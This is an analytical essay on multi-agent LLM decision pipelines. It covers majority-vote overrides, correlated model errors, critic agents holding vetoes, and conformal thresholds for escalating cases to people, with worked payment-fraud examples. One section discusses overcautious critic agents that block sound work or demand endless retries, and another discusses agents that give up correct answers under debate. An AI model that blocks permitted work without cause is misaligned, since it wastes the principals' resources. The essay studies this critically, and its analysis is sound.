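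In six of the nine wrong reversals, the lone agent was the Rigorous Auditor, which was instructed not to give way. Standing firm is one sign the classifier uses to recognize a correct minority, so this agent may look convincing even when it is wrong. None of the 22 features identifies the agent, so the classifier cannot learn that firmness means less from the Auditor. Six out of nine is weak evidence without knowing how often the Auditor stood alone, but a company that rewrites its agents' prompts should expect to retrain the classifier.

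### The best agent alone

He and colleagues compare their system with majority voting but not with the strongest of the three agents working alone. The missing comparison could matter more than the choice of threshold. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, made that comparison using three open models and 150 competition mathematics problems. They took the majority answer from 16 attempts by one model and replaced it if enough of eight attempts by another model agreed on a different answer. When Qwen3-30B corrected a weaker DeepSeek model this way, with five of the eight attempts required to agree, accuracy rose by 14 points, but Qwen3-30B alone did slightly better still. Ma and Zhang could not establish an improvement over the stronger model alone in any of the six pairings.

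Corrections worked better when they used a different kind of evidence. In another test, the model that cast the original vote wrote eight programs to calculate the answer, and their result replaced the vote only if at least six agreed. This corrected 2.6 answers per hundred and made no correct answers wrong. Asking the same model to reason through the problem again changed almost nothing.

Requiring more agreement reduced the number of reversals but didn't always make them more reliable. When the stronger models did the correcting, 84% of reversals were right when seven of eight attempts had to agree, but only 54% when all eight did. Such a strict rule leaves little data to check, and the 54% figure rests on just five questions, so it doesn't show that requiring unanimity is harmful.

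Majority votes in larger panels can also be less accurate than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote was sometimes wrong even when a model had the correct answer.

### Different vendors, similar mistakes

He and colleagues drew their agents from three vendors so that they would share fewer blind spots. They cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes. In one part of that study, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

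When only one of three agents is right, the other two can outvote it only if they choose the same wrong answer. If errors were scattered across different answers, most such cases would end in a three-way tie, which nobody would mistake for a consensus.

Choosing models from different vendors gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no advantage in mixing model lineages. Pairs from the same lineage agreed on 42.0% of their errors, and other pairs agreed on 43.9%.

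The problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities, and their average errors on each item correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of outliers.

Adding agents doesn't solve it either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models still supplied only about two effective votes. But when they took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two that made similar mistakes with individually weaker ones, the panel's errors became more varied and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A team choosing agents should therefore compare their errors on past cases instead of relying on the vendor's name.

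### Comparing the arguments where they part

Minority Sentinel relies mostly on measures of how the agents behaved, plus a few GPT-4o scores of their reasoning. AgentAuditor, the system described in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, examines the reasoning directly. It breaks each agent's answer into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, producing a tree in which agents share a path until their reasoning differs. At each fork, another language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch based on whether its facts and logic are sound and whether it uses the problem's conditions correctly. If the model's confidence is low, the system keeps several branches open and compares the complete arguments at the end.

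Merging removes much of the majority's advantage in numbers, because two agents making the same mistake produce one branch. The auditing model can still see how many agents support each branch, so it may favor the majority's branch. To counter this, the developers trained it on past cases where only a minority was right, rewarding it for choosing the minority's branch. Another system, *ARBITER* (2026), keeps the most common answer unless additional evidence from the same model favors another answer on balance.

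AgentAuditor beat majority voting by an average of 2.7 to 3.6 points in tests with five ways of organizing a debate and four sets of questions. An ordinary language-model judge also beat majority voting, by an average of 0.8 to 1.8 points, so judges don't always lose to majority voting as GPT-4o did in the Minority Sentinel study.

Separate results for right and wrong majorities are more informative. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor kept 97.3% of correct majority answers and rescued 65.3% of correct minority answers. On AMC, a set of competition problems, it kept 91.7% and rescued 81.8%, but the sample may have included as few as 12 correct majorities. The comparison with an ordinary judge is less clear. The results table lists the judge's rescue rate on GSM8K as only 6.7%, but the text gives AgentAuditor a lead of roughly nine points on both sets, which would put the judge at about 56%. The table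 may be missing a digit.

All of these tests used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit shrank as the models improved. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points to panels built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points to panels built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where majority voting was already right more than 92% of the time. Panels of today's strongest models might gain even less on questions like these, although harder questions would leave more room for improvement.

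### Adopting an answer takes more evidence than stopping

In the example of the invoice with the new bank account number, the objecting agent might propose paying the supplier's old account instead. If the supplier really has closed that account, this answer is also wrong, even though the agent was right to be suspicious. A serious doubt about the new account is enough to hold the payment, but the company needs to know that the old account is correct before adopting the agent's proposal.

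Let q be the probability that the majority's answer is wrong and m the probability that the minority's answer is right. Since both sides can be wrong, m may be smaller than q. If a wrong answer costs C and stopping costs S whatever the truth is, the expected costs are:

- following the majority: qC
- adopting the minority's answer: (1 − m)C
- stopping: S

Stopping is better than following the majority when q > S/C, and adopting the minority's answer is better than stopping when m > 1 − S/C. With the payment figures used earlier (100 for a fraud, 5 for any hold), the company should still hold a payment when q exceeds 5%, but it should adopt the objector's answer only if that answer is more than 95% likely to be right. Minority Sentinel's reversals were right 81% of the time, so by that standard they should, on average, have been stops. Adopting becomes more attractive as S rises, and it may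 be the only way to act on an objection when a system has to answer at once.

The same comparison applies to all 686 split votes. The majority was wrong in at least 175 of them, and Minority Sentinel's net gain of 30 correct answers leaves at least 145 wrong. Stopping at every split would therefore cost less than using the classifier if a stop cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong answer. It would interrupt 39% of all decisions, so a company that sends every stop to a person should check that it can afford the reviewers.

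When the majority is wrong, often no agent has the right answer. Ma and Zhang found that when the majority of 16 attempts was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time. In the Minority Sentinel study, the minority was right on 175 of the roughly 451 questions that the majority got wrong, or 39%. No method of choosing between the agents' answers could have fixed the rest. Stopping the decision whenever the agents disagreed could have caught some of those errors, but neither choosing another answer nor stopping on dissent helps when all the agents make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the about 0.02% expected if the judges had erred independently.

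A stopping rule also needs less elaborate data. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* tested panels drawn from 28 models that voted to accept or reject claims, solutions and computer programs. The study chose each voting threshold on half of the items and measured the losses on the other half, which avoids the main weakness in Minority Sentinel's results. Choosing the threshold from the agents' error rates and the relative seriousness of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections reduced the average loss from 60.3 under majority voting to 52.5, on the study's scale. Also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.8. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from the first step, which uses information a company can estimate from past decisions without analyzing how its agents argued.

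## Giving one agent or party a standing veto

Counting objections doesn't work when only one agent can detect the problem. Suppose again that the payments company's three agents can't detect 30% of harmful payments. The company adds a fourth agent that reads the log of phone calls with suppliers. It detects 80% of the harmful payments that the others can't, and it wrongly objects to 1% of sound payments. If stopping a payment takes two objections, the new agent adds almost nothing, because no other agent objects to the payments that only it can detect. If it can stop a payment alone, and 1% of payments are harmful, it stops another 2.4 harmful payments per thousand payments. At the earlier costs of 100 for a missed harm and 5 for a false block, this saves 240 per thousand payments and adds about 50 in false blocks.

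The fourth agent then has a standing veto, so its role lets it stop a decision even if all the other agents disagree. The company can still require at least two of the other agents to object before their objections stop a decision.

### Critics that send work back

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system of more than 50 agents that their company, Isotopes AI, runs for financial analysis. A planner writes a plan and lists the tests that the result must pass, and the user approves both before any work starts. Other agents then write and run the code. One critic checks the plan, one checks the code, one checks the charts, and one checks whether the output meets the user's request. Each critic can block work in its own field, and work moves forward only when they all approve. The critics check different things,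 so strictly speaking they aren't a panel. In the recorded sessions, no critic approved what another rejected.

After a rejection, the agents that did the work try again under the same plan, sometimes with a stronger model. If the critics keep rejecting the result, the system asks the user for a new plan.

Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed every critic the first time. Critics objected in the other 392, and 351 of those (89.5%) ended without the user rejecting the result. Users rejected the remaining 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. The paper's headline claim that the system intercepts over 90% of errors counts the 130 clean sessions as successes, although the critics intercepted nothing in them. The 7.9% may also understate the error rate, since users can accept a report without noticing its mistakes.

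Vijayaraghavan and colleagues treat the 75% of sessions with an objection as the error rate before review. That is correct only if every objection was justified, and they did not measure how often critics rejected sound work. They argue that these mistaken rejections correct themselves because later attempts converge on approval. But every unnecessary retry costs money, and rechecking can introduce errors. When they asked a single model to verify an invoice reconciliation it had got right, it switched to a wrong answer in three of five trials.

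Retries took 21.8% of the processing time in the 392 sessions and 38.6% of the credits charged to customers, which means they raised charges by about 63%. On one test reconciliation, the full system was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent in 6 of 10. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. The full system also planned and ran its code differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes.

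A veto that only sends work back is weaker than one that stops the decision. Suppose a reviewing agent catches 60% of fraudulent payments, and the agent proposing a payment can submit it up to three times, rewriting the justification after each rejection. If the reviewer's chance of catching the fraud is the same and independent each time, it rejects all three submissions only 22% of the time. Retrying makes sense for a report, which the agents can fix, but a new justification doesn't make a fraudulent payment legitimate, so the company should reconsider a blocked payment only when it has new evidence.

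### Specialists that see only the doubtful cases

*Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) presents a compliance workflow that reviews chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. A content agent labels each reply safe, unsafe or uncertain. Replies labelled safe pass. A triage agent sends the rest to a risk agent or a legal agent, and cases that remain uncertain go to a person. The routes are fixed and can't loop. All the agents run on GPT-5 with different instructions.

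Each agent labels a reply one, three or five times and goes with the majority of its own answers. The baseline is a single agent that reasons step by step. The test set had 112 replies, 44 of them unsafe, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| | Single agent | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Human reviews | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
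| Unsafe replies labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe replies labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from how the study scores human reviews. The figures are consistent only if a case sent to a person counts as an error. With one sample, the workflow labels about 20 more replies correctly than the baseline, and 17 of those come from sending fewer cases to review. Wrong labels fall only from 15.0 to 12.2.

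Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed unsafe reply is than a review or a false block. The one-sample workflow saves 17 reviews and 3.6 false blocks per run, but lets through 0.8 more unsafe replies. If human reviewers decide correctly, the single agent is still the better choice when one missed unsafe reply is worse than about 21 reviews plus four or five false blocks. A hospital answering suicidal patients might well judge a missed reply to be that bad. However, the difference in missed unsafe replies is within the margin of error, and one apparent miss was a message about a suicide hotline that was wrongly labelled unsafe in the benchmark.

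The order of the agents matters more for vetoes. The risk and legal agents see only replies that the content agent didn't pass, so they can't stop anything it wrongly approves. For example, a reply might discourage self-harm but break a privacy law. If the content agent labels it safe, the legal agent never reads it. The risk and legal agents can clear replies that the content agent doubted, which reduces reviews and false blocks but can only increase missed harms. To have a real veto, the legal agent would have to read every reply, which would take at least one more model call each time.

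Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because the content agent's majority answer decides the outcome. If three of its five answers are "safe", the reply passes despite the other two. Joshi and Rudow suggest escalating at two doubtful answers out of five. To support this, they reran only cases the workflow had already got wrong, so their results don't show how many more sound replies the lower threshold would escalate.

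### When each party sees only its own records

The content agent's errors show what happens when a veto holder doesn't see the case. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) looks at voters who see the proposal but only part of the evidence. Several organisations apply the same published rule, such as a voltage limit for transistors in spacecraft. Each has private test results showing that the limit is wrong for some parts, and none wants to share them. In small synthetic tests, three simulated organisations voted on edits to the shared rule, each using its own records.

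Under majority voting, an edit that harmed one organisation passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. When two organisations wanted opposite corrections, each won in turn, and the shared rule swung back and forth. These failures are an argument for giving the affected party a veto.

Requiring unanimity also failed. When the records contained errors, a party that was wrong vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 randomly generated ledgers (16%). In another test, the only new limit that all three parties accepted extended into a range where one of them had no test results, and it broke as many cases as it fixed.

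Vetoes also failed to stop a party that lied. One organisation gave a false value for its own exception, and no other party vetoed the edit because even the false value was better than leaving the rule alone. The organisation then got 0.65% of its own cases wrong, which nobody else could see. The payments company would have the same problem if a warehouse agent falsely reported that goods had arrived and the other agents checked only the price and bank details. Giving those agents vetoes wouldn't help unless one of them could also check the delivery.

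A veto can also reveal private information. One organisation estimated another party's secret limit at 37 by making nine proposals and watching how that party voted; the true limit was 38. A fraudster who can submit many small invoices and see which ones the company holds could learn an agent's limits in a similar way.

### Making an objector show evidence

O'Hare also tried a repair in which a veto stands only if an independent test house re-measures the disputed cases and confirms the objection. This resolved the conflicts, and the parties had to reveal only 1 to 13 records. But the simulation used the true answers as the re-measurement, so the check always upheld correct vetoes and rejected wrong ones. This guaranteed that the repair would work, so the result doesn't show how well a real test house would do.

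O'Hare acknowledges this and leaves voting out of the final design. Instead, a neutral body would test each edit on labelled cases that no party had chosen. As far as O'Hare knows, nobody has such a set of cases for any of the uses the paper considers.

An imperfect check can still be worth paying for. Suppose the original three payment agents have independent errors and the base rate is 1%. Two objections still block a payment, but a single objection prompts a phone call to the supplier, on a number the company already had. If the call confirms 90% of correct objections and wrongly confirms 10% of mistaken ones, this rule saves 804 per thousand payments before the cost of the calls, compared with 612 for the two-objection rule alone. It needs 137 calls per thousand payments, so it is worthwhile if each call costs less than about 1.4, or a little over a quarter of the cost of a false block.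 A perfect check would be worth up to 2.1 per call.

A reviewer can check an objection only if it is specific. In one of the Isotopes AI sessions, the code critic rejected data taken from healthcare invoices because the invoice numbers were missing, which anyone can confirm by looking at the data. An objection like "This invoice seems unusual" gives a reviewer nothing to look up. Agreeing on the tests before work starts also helps, because the critic then has to say which test the work failed.

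But a strict evidence requirement would exclude some correct objections. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the 41 rejected sessions to misunderstood requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that the critics lacked the context to judge. An agent might sense such a problem without being able to prove it. We would let an objection block a payment immediately if it comes with checkable evidence, and send any other objection to a person.

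### The agent that always objects

If 1% of payments are unsound, an agent that vetoes every payment blocks 990 sound ones per thousand, which costs 4,950 and prevents 1,000 in harm. A faulty agent therefore costs much more with a standing veto than with a single vote.

Most overcautious agents are harder to spot. Of the 392 Isotopes AI sessions with an objection, 109 needed six or more extra rounds. Those 109 used 68% of all the credits spent on retries, or about 49 per session, compared with about 4 for sessions that needed one or two extra rounds. Many of them were probably difficult jobs, but without a count of wrong rejections, the company can't tell a difficult job from a critic that is impossible to satisfy.

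The cost rule gives a test for withdrawing a veto. With the payment costs used here, a veto is worth keeping only if more than 4.8% of the payments that it alone stops are harmful. If 62 such payments in a row turn out to be sound, the agent probably falls short of that rate, because an agent exactly at 4.8% would have such a run less than 5% of the time. To apply this test, the company has to find out whether each held payment was harmful.

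Losing the veto doesn't have to mean leaving the panel. The agent's objection could still count as one vote, or prompt a phone call.

### Who may lift a veto

At Isotopes AI, a critic lifts its veto by approving a revised version, and the agents that did the work can never approve it. Users take over after repeated rejections and decide whether to proceed when the work breaks a policy. A person resolves contradictory demands from critics. In the compliance workflow, the risk or legal agent can clear a reply that the content agent objected to. That is reasonable if the objection concerns law or business risk, but a legal agent has no obvious authority to overrule a concern about self-harm.

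Letting the user approve a policy breach is risky, because the user is often the one who wants the work finished. In a payments department, neither the buyer waiting for the goods nor the agent that proposed paying the invoice should be able to release it once it's held. The decision should go to someone who can see the evidence behind the objection and has nothing to gain from a quick payment, though that person will sometimes be wrong. The company should also set a deadline for the decision, because leaving a sound payment on hold is still a false block.

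## Acting only when the panel's uncertainty is low enough

A vote doesn't show how sure an agent is. One agent may think an invoice is 60% likely to be genuine and another 99%, yet both approve it. If every agent states a probability, the pipeline can act when the panel is sure enough and escalate the other cases, so one agent's serious doubt can stop a payment without a formal veto. However, language models' stated probabilities are unreliable, and answers given a 95% probability may be right much less often. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that addresses this by comparing the stated probabilities with a calibration set of past cases with known outcomes.

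*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents Conformal Social Choice, a system for deciding when a debating panel may act and when a person should take over.

### From stated probabilities to a cut-off

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answered multiple-choice questions. Each agent first gave a probability for every option without seeing the others' answers. In three further rounds, it read a summary of everyone's latest reasoning and probabilities and then gave new ones. After any round, the system can average the three agents' probabilities, with equal weights. If P(y) is the average probability of answer y, the score of that answer is

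s(y) = 1 − P(y),

so an answer that the panel thinks unlikely has a high score. For each of the n questions in the calibration set, the system works out the score of the answer that was actually right. It sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and α is how often the designer will tolerate losing the right answer. Call that score q. On a new question, an answer survives if P(y) is at least 1 − q. If exactly one answer survives, the system acts on it. If several survive, it escalates the case along with the list of survivors. If none do, a person reviews the case from scratch.

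Suppose the payments company has to decide whether to pay a supplier's new account, its old account or neither. It has 99 past invoices and sets α at 5%, so it needs the score in position 95. If that score is 0.72, the cut-off is 0.28, or 28%. Two agents give the new account 95%, the old one 4% and neither 1%. The third gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. The averages are 65%, 32.7% and 2.3%, so both accounts are above the cut-off and a person has to decide. If the third agent had given the old account 60% and the new one 35%, the averages would have been 75%, 22.7% and 2.3%, and the company would have paid the new account. A majority vote would have chosen the new account in both cases.

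The cut-off therefore determines how confident a lone objector has to be to stop the decision, and it can leave the objector with no power at all. One agent in three can add at most 33.3 percentage points to an answer's average. If the other two are certain of their answer, the objector can't raise its own answer above one third or pull theirs below two thirds. With a cut-off between those two values, the panel would act however strongly the objector disagreed.

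In practice, a low uncertainty cut-off can let one agent stop a decision over a small doubt. For physics questions, the cut-off after the last round was 0.463 with α at 10%. With α at 5%, it was 0.027, so an agent could stop the decision by assigning about 8% probability to another answer. For law questions, the cut-off was 0.003, and assigning 1% to another answer was enough.

### How many unanimous errors it caught

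Wang and colleagues tested the system on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. They used half of the questions for calibration and the other 4,158 for testing, with a separate cut-off for each subject and round. The three agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of the test questions, and they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 469 of those (23.9%). Including questions on which they had agreed from the start, the agents were unanimously wrong on 586 questions in the final round.

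With α at 5%, more than one answer remained on 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%), so the system would have escalated them. But it would also have escalated 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the agents agreed on the right answer. That is about 1,095 unnecessary escalations, or 2.3 for each unanimous error it caught.

Those figures come from a single check after the final round. In a separate analysis, the system checked after every round, acted as soon as exactly one answer remained, and escalated the question if that never happened. The table compares this system with a panel that stops as soon as all three agents agree. Both accuracy columns exclude questions that reached a single answer only in the final round.

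| Subject | Questions escalated | Accuracy when one answer survived | Accuracy when all agents agreed | Unanimous errors caught in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 93.8% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 97.5% |
| Health | 65.8% | 93.0% | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Psychology | 45.9% | 94.7% | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| Economics | 26.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Chemistry | 21.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
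| Physics | 12.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% | 70.7% |
| Mathematics | 1.8% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 11.4% |

Across all eight subjects, the system escalated about 37% of the questions. Its answers to the questions it settled before the final round were 90.0% to 96.8% accurate. Wang and colleagues call this a selection effect, because the system leaves the harder questions to people rather than reasoning any better. The law figure rests on only about 30 questions, of which the system answered 27 correctly. It settled four more law questions in the final round and got one wrong.

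In mathematics, the system caught only 4 of the 35 unanimous errors. The panel's majority answer was already right 94.2% of the time, and setting α at 5% allows the system to lose the right answer on 5% of questions, so it could meet its target while escalating almost nothing. A designer who wants to catch most of a panel's errors has to set α well below the panel's error rate.

With α at 1%, the system acted on about 22% of the questions instead of 63%, and on none of the law questions. Debate makes the agents more confident even when they are wrong, so on the worst calibration questions the right answer ends up with an average probability close to zero. The cut-off has to be almost as low to include that answer, so nearly every option survives. In law, an average of 9.2 options survived the final round.

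### Record objections before the discussion starts

Four-fifths of the unanimous errors in the final round (469 of 586) began as disagreements. A rule that counted objections only after the debate would have found no objections to these errors. After one round of debate, 278 of the disputed questions had already reached a unanimous wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that social pressure among the agents is to blame. They had each model revise its own answers alone over several rounds, but they compared only the accuracy of this method with the debate's, not how often the three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The 23.9% may also include questions on which all three agents started with wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often correct objectors gave in.

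Discussion was still useful. At least 69% of the disputed questions ended with all three agents agreeing on the right answer, and in engineering the majority's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%. These results are a reason to keep the discussion, as long as the pipeline saves each agent's first answer.

The published counts also show how well those first answers would have worked as a dissent-override rule. The last row of the table gives the result if the system had let the debate run but escalated every question on which the first answers differed. The result is a range because the counts don't include how many initially unanimous panels later split. The other rows are rules that Wang and colleagues tested after the final round.

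| Escalate when | Unanimous errors caught | Unanimous right answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| More than one answer survives the conformal cut-off | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| The top answer's average probability is below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| The top answer's average probability is below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| The average probabilities are too spread out (tuned entropy threshold) | 80.0% | 35.1% |
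| The agents' first answers differed | 80.0% | 39–44% |

The simple thresholds caught nearly as many errors as the conformal cut-off. Compared with the plain 95% threshold, which needs no calibration set, the conformal cut-off caught about 15 more errors but escalated about 175 more correct answers. It is the better choice of the two only if missing an error is more than about 12 times as harmful as escalating a correct answer.

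Wang and colleagues accept that simple thresholds catch errors about as well as their method, but argue that their method also provides a guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the reviewer. The list is of little use in law, where it contained 6.9 options on average. It adds nothing when the only choice is to approve or block, because a list of both options only shows that the panel is unsure.

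The rule in the last row escalates more correct answers than any other rule, but it needs no stated probabilities and no tuning. A payments company could soften it by letting discussion cancel an early objection only if someone produces new evidence. The objection would stand if the objecting agent merely changed its mind after reading the others' opinions.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

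The right answer survives with probability at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. With 99 past invoices and one new one, for example, exchangeability makes the score of the new invoice's right answer equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th-lowest past score, in which case the right answer survives.

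That argument holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate. If they are poor, more answers survive and more cases go to people. When Wang and colleagues repeated the random split 20 times, the right answer survived in 94.4% to 95.6% of cases on average, depending on the subject and round.

But even if the set usually contains the right answer, the system can have a high error rate on the cases where it acts. In law, the final-round set contained the right answer 96.4% of the time, mostly because so many options remained in it. The system left only about 18 unanimous law answers unflagged in that round, and about 4 of them (22%) were wrong. If a system acts on a share a of its cases, the guarantee limits the error rate among those cases only to α/a. With α at 5%, that limit is 10% for a system that acts on half of its cases and 83% for one that acts on 6%.

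The designer also has to choose the round in advance. If the system checks after each of the four rounds and stops as soon as only one answer survives, a wrong answer has four chances to be that survivor, and the total risk could be as high as four times α. Dividing α by four would restore the guarantee, but each round would then have to use an α of 1.25%, not far above the level at which the system could settle no law questions.

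### A budget for wrong actions

Some of the same researchers have a second method that does allow the system to stop at any round. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, look up how often the panel was right in similar past cases. They reduce the state of the debate to two numbers, the top answer's average probability and its lead over the second answer. The system then finds the k past cases with the closest numbers at the same round, and calculates

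lower bound = share of those cases the panel got right − b − √(ln(400) / 2k).

The term b allows for differences between the past cases and the new one, and the last term allows for luck in a small sample. The 400 is 4 × 3 / 0.03, from four rounds, three values of k (128, 256 and 512) and a 3% chance of failure. The system uses whichever k gives the highest bound. It acts as soon as the bound reaches a set level, and escalates if it never does.

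The designer sets a budget for the probability that the system acts and is wrong. Of that budget, 3 percentage points cover the chance that the bound fails, and 2 cover whatever the two numbers leave out. The rest is the error rate the system may accept when it acts. A budget of 15% leaves 10%, so the system acts once the bound reaches 90%.

These settings rule out strict budgets. Even if the panel was right in all 512 similar cases and b was zero, the bound would be only 92.4%, so the system would never act with a budget below about 12.6%. The payments company wants to be at least 95.2% sure that a payment is sound. To show that with the same formula, it would need about 1,300 similar past payments that the panel judged without error.

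Wang and colleagues used much larger budgets. On MMLU-Pro the budget was 38%, although a panel that always acted would have been wrong only 16% of the time. The budget exceeded the panel's error rate on all six benchmarks. They report that the system used only 9–12% of its budget on the four larger benchmarks, but this is weak evidence, since a panel that never escalated would also have stayed within budget.

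The better evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, where the system acted on 71.1% of the questions and was right on 93.9% of those it acted on. But a simple confidence threshold tuned to act on the same share was right on 93.8%. The method adds a way to turn a budget into a rule before deployment.

Its guarantee requires more assumptions than the conformal one. New cases still have to resemble the calibration cases, and the system has to decide using only what the agents have said so far. b also has to be large enough, and the two numbers must not understate the risk by more than 2 points among the cases that look safe enough to act on.

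That last assumption is doubtful for a panel with specialists. The lookup would treat two invoices with the same average probabilities as the same case, even if the doubt about one came from a generalist that is often unsure and the doubt about the other came from the only agent that reads the phone log.

### An AI judge that may abstain

Neither of these methods directly limits how many of the automatic decisions are wrong, which is probably the first figure a payments company would ask for. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method that does, but for a single AI judge rather than a panel. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false" show little uncertainty, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and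 asks the judge again. If the uncertainty is still too high, the judge abstains and the case goes to a person.

To set the two uncertainty thresholds, the system counts the verdicts it would have accepted in the calibration set and how many were wrong. It then uses the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. With more data, the observed error rate can be closer to this limit. To support a limit of 5%, at most 4 of 200 accepted verdicts (2%) can be wrong, or 38 of 1,000 (3.8%).

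The calibration cases must be independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and the designer must fix the thresholds before looking at the calibration data. The main version of the system breaks the second condition because it searches many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also offer a version that corrects for this search. Even if every accepted verdict is correct, the system needs 59 of them to meet a 5% error limit without the correction, and 328 with it if the system searches a million pairs. A company could avoid most of this increase by choosing the thresholds on one half of its data and calculating the error limit on the other.

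In tests with two answering models, four judges and four sets of questions, the error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over 100 random splits, never exceeded the target. That average doesn't show how often a single calibration misses the target, which is what the guarantee concerns. The tests also relied on another language model to decide whether the judge had been right, by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

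With a strict limit of 5%, the best combination accepted only 21% of its verdicts, and the judges accepted almost none on HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several sources. Searching for evidence made a large difference at looser limits. At 20%, it raised the share of verdicts one judge accepted on Natural Questions from 7% to 82%. This supports looking for more evidence before escalating. For example, the payments company might phone a supplier before asking a manager.

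Web results change, so the judge may see different evidence later. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later, most of the pages were different, but the error rates stayed within their targets. Payments are a harder case than web search because fraudsters change their tactics to get past the panel.

### When harm is rare

If 1% of payments are harmful, a pipeline that approves everything satisfies all three guarantees at the 5% level. The right answer is in its set 99% of the time, it acts wrongly in 1% of cases, and 1% of its verdicts are wrong. Each guarantee limits an error rate that includes both missed harms and false blocks, so all three can hold even when every harmful payment is approved.

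One remedy is to calibrate on harmful cases alone. The company would use its past frauds to set the cut-off on the panel's estimated probability of harm so that, on average, at least 95% of similar frauds would exceed it. The conformal formula requires at least 19 known frauds for this, or roughly 1,900 past payments at a 1% base rate. This cut-off does not limit false blocks. If the agents can barely tell frauds from sound payments, it will hold nearly every payment, and the company would still need the cost rule to decide whether holding so many is worthwhile.

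### Errors on which the panel agrees

In 117 of the 586 unanimous errors in the debates, the agents' first answers were already unanimous, so recording early objections would not have exposed these errors. The conformal cut-off could still catch some of them, because agents that choose the same answer may assign it different probabilities. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) looks for other signs that an agreed verdict may be unreliable.

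Their panels choose the better of two answers. They fit a statistical model of how each judge tends to respond, then use it to predict each judge's preference from the other judges' responses. This produces three warning signs:

- The predicted preferences average close to 50%.
- A judge is unsure, or its confidence doesn't match the prediction.
- The model predicts that the preference would shift if someone swapped the order of the answers or made the marking instructions stricter.

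The system converts each sign into a percentile by comparing it with other cases, then combines the percentiles into one risk score, which is high if any percentile is very high. Neither step requires cases with known outcomes. In one example, four of five judges agreed on the wrong answer, but the three signs were at the 98th, 97th and 83rd percentiles, so the risk score was 0.955 out of 1.

The third sign is indirect because it uses each judge's typical reaction to a change in order or instructions, rather than how often the judges changed their minds about that particular case. It also takes extra work. On two of the benchmarks, the five judges gave 30 verdicts per case.

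Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks. When at least 80% of the judges agreed, it separated right verdicts from wrong ones better on average than four simpler measures of uncertainty. In the strictest test, which used only unanimous verdicts, a wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a right one 69.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best simpler measure and 50% for guessing. Some other results were weaker. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, for example, the score did little better than chance when the judges' average confidence was at least 80%.

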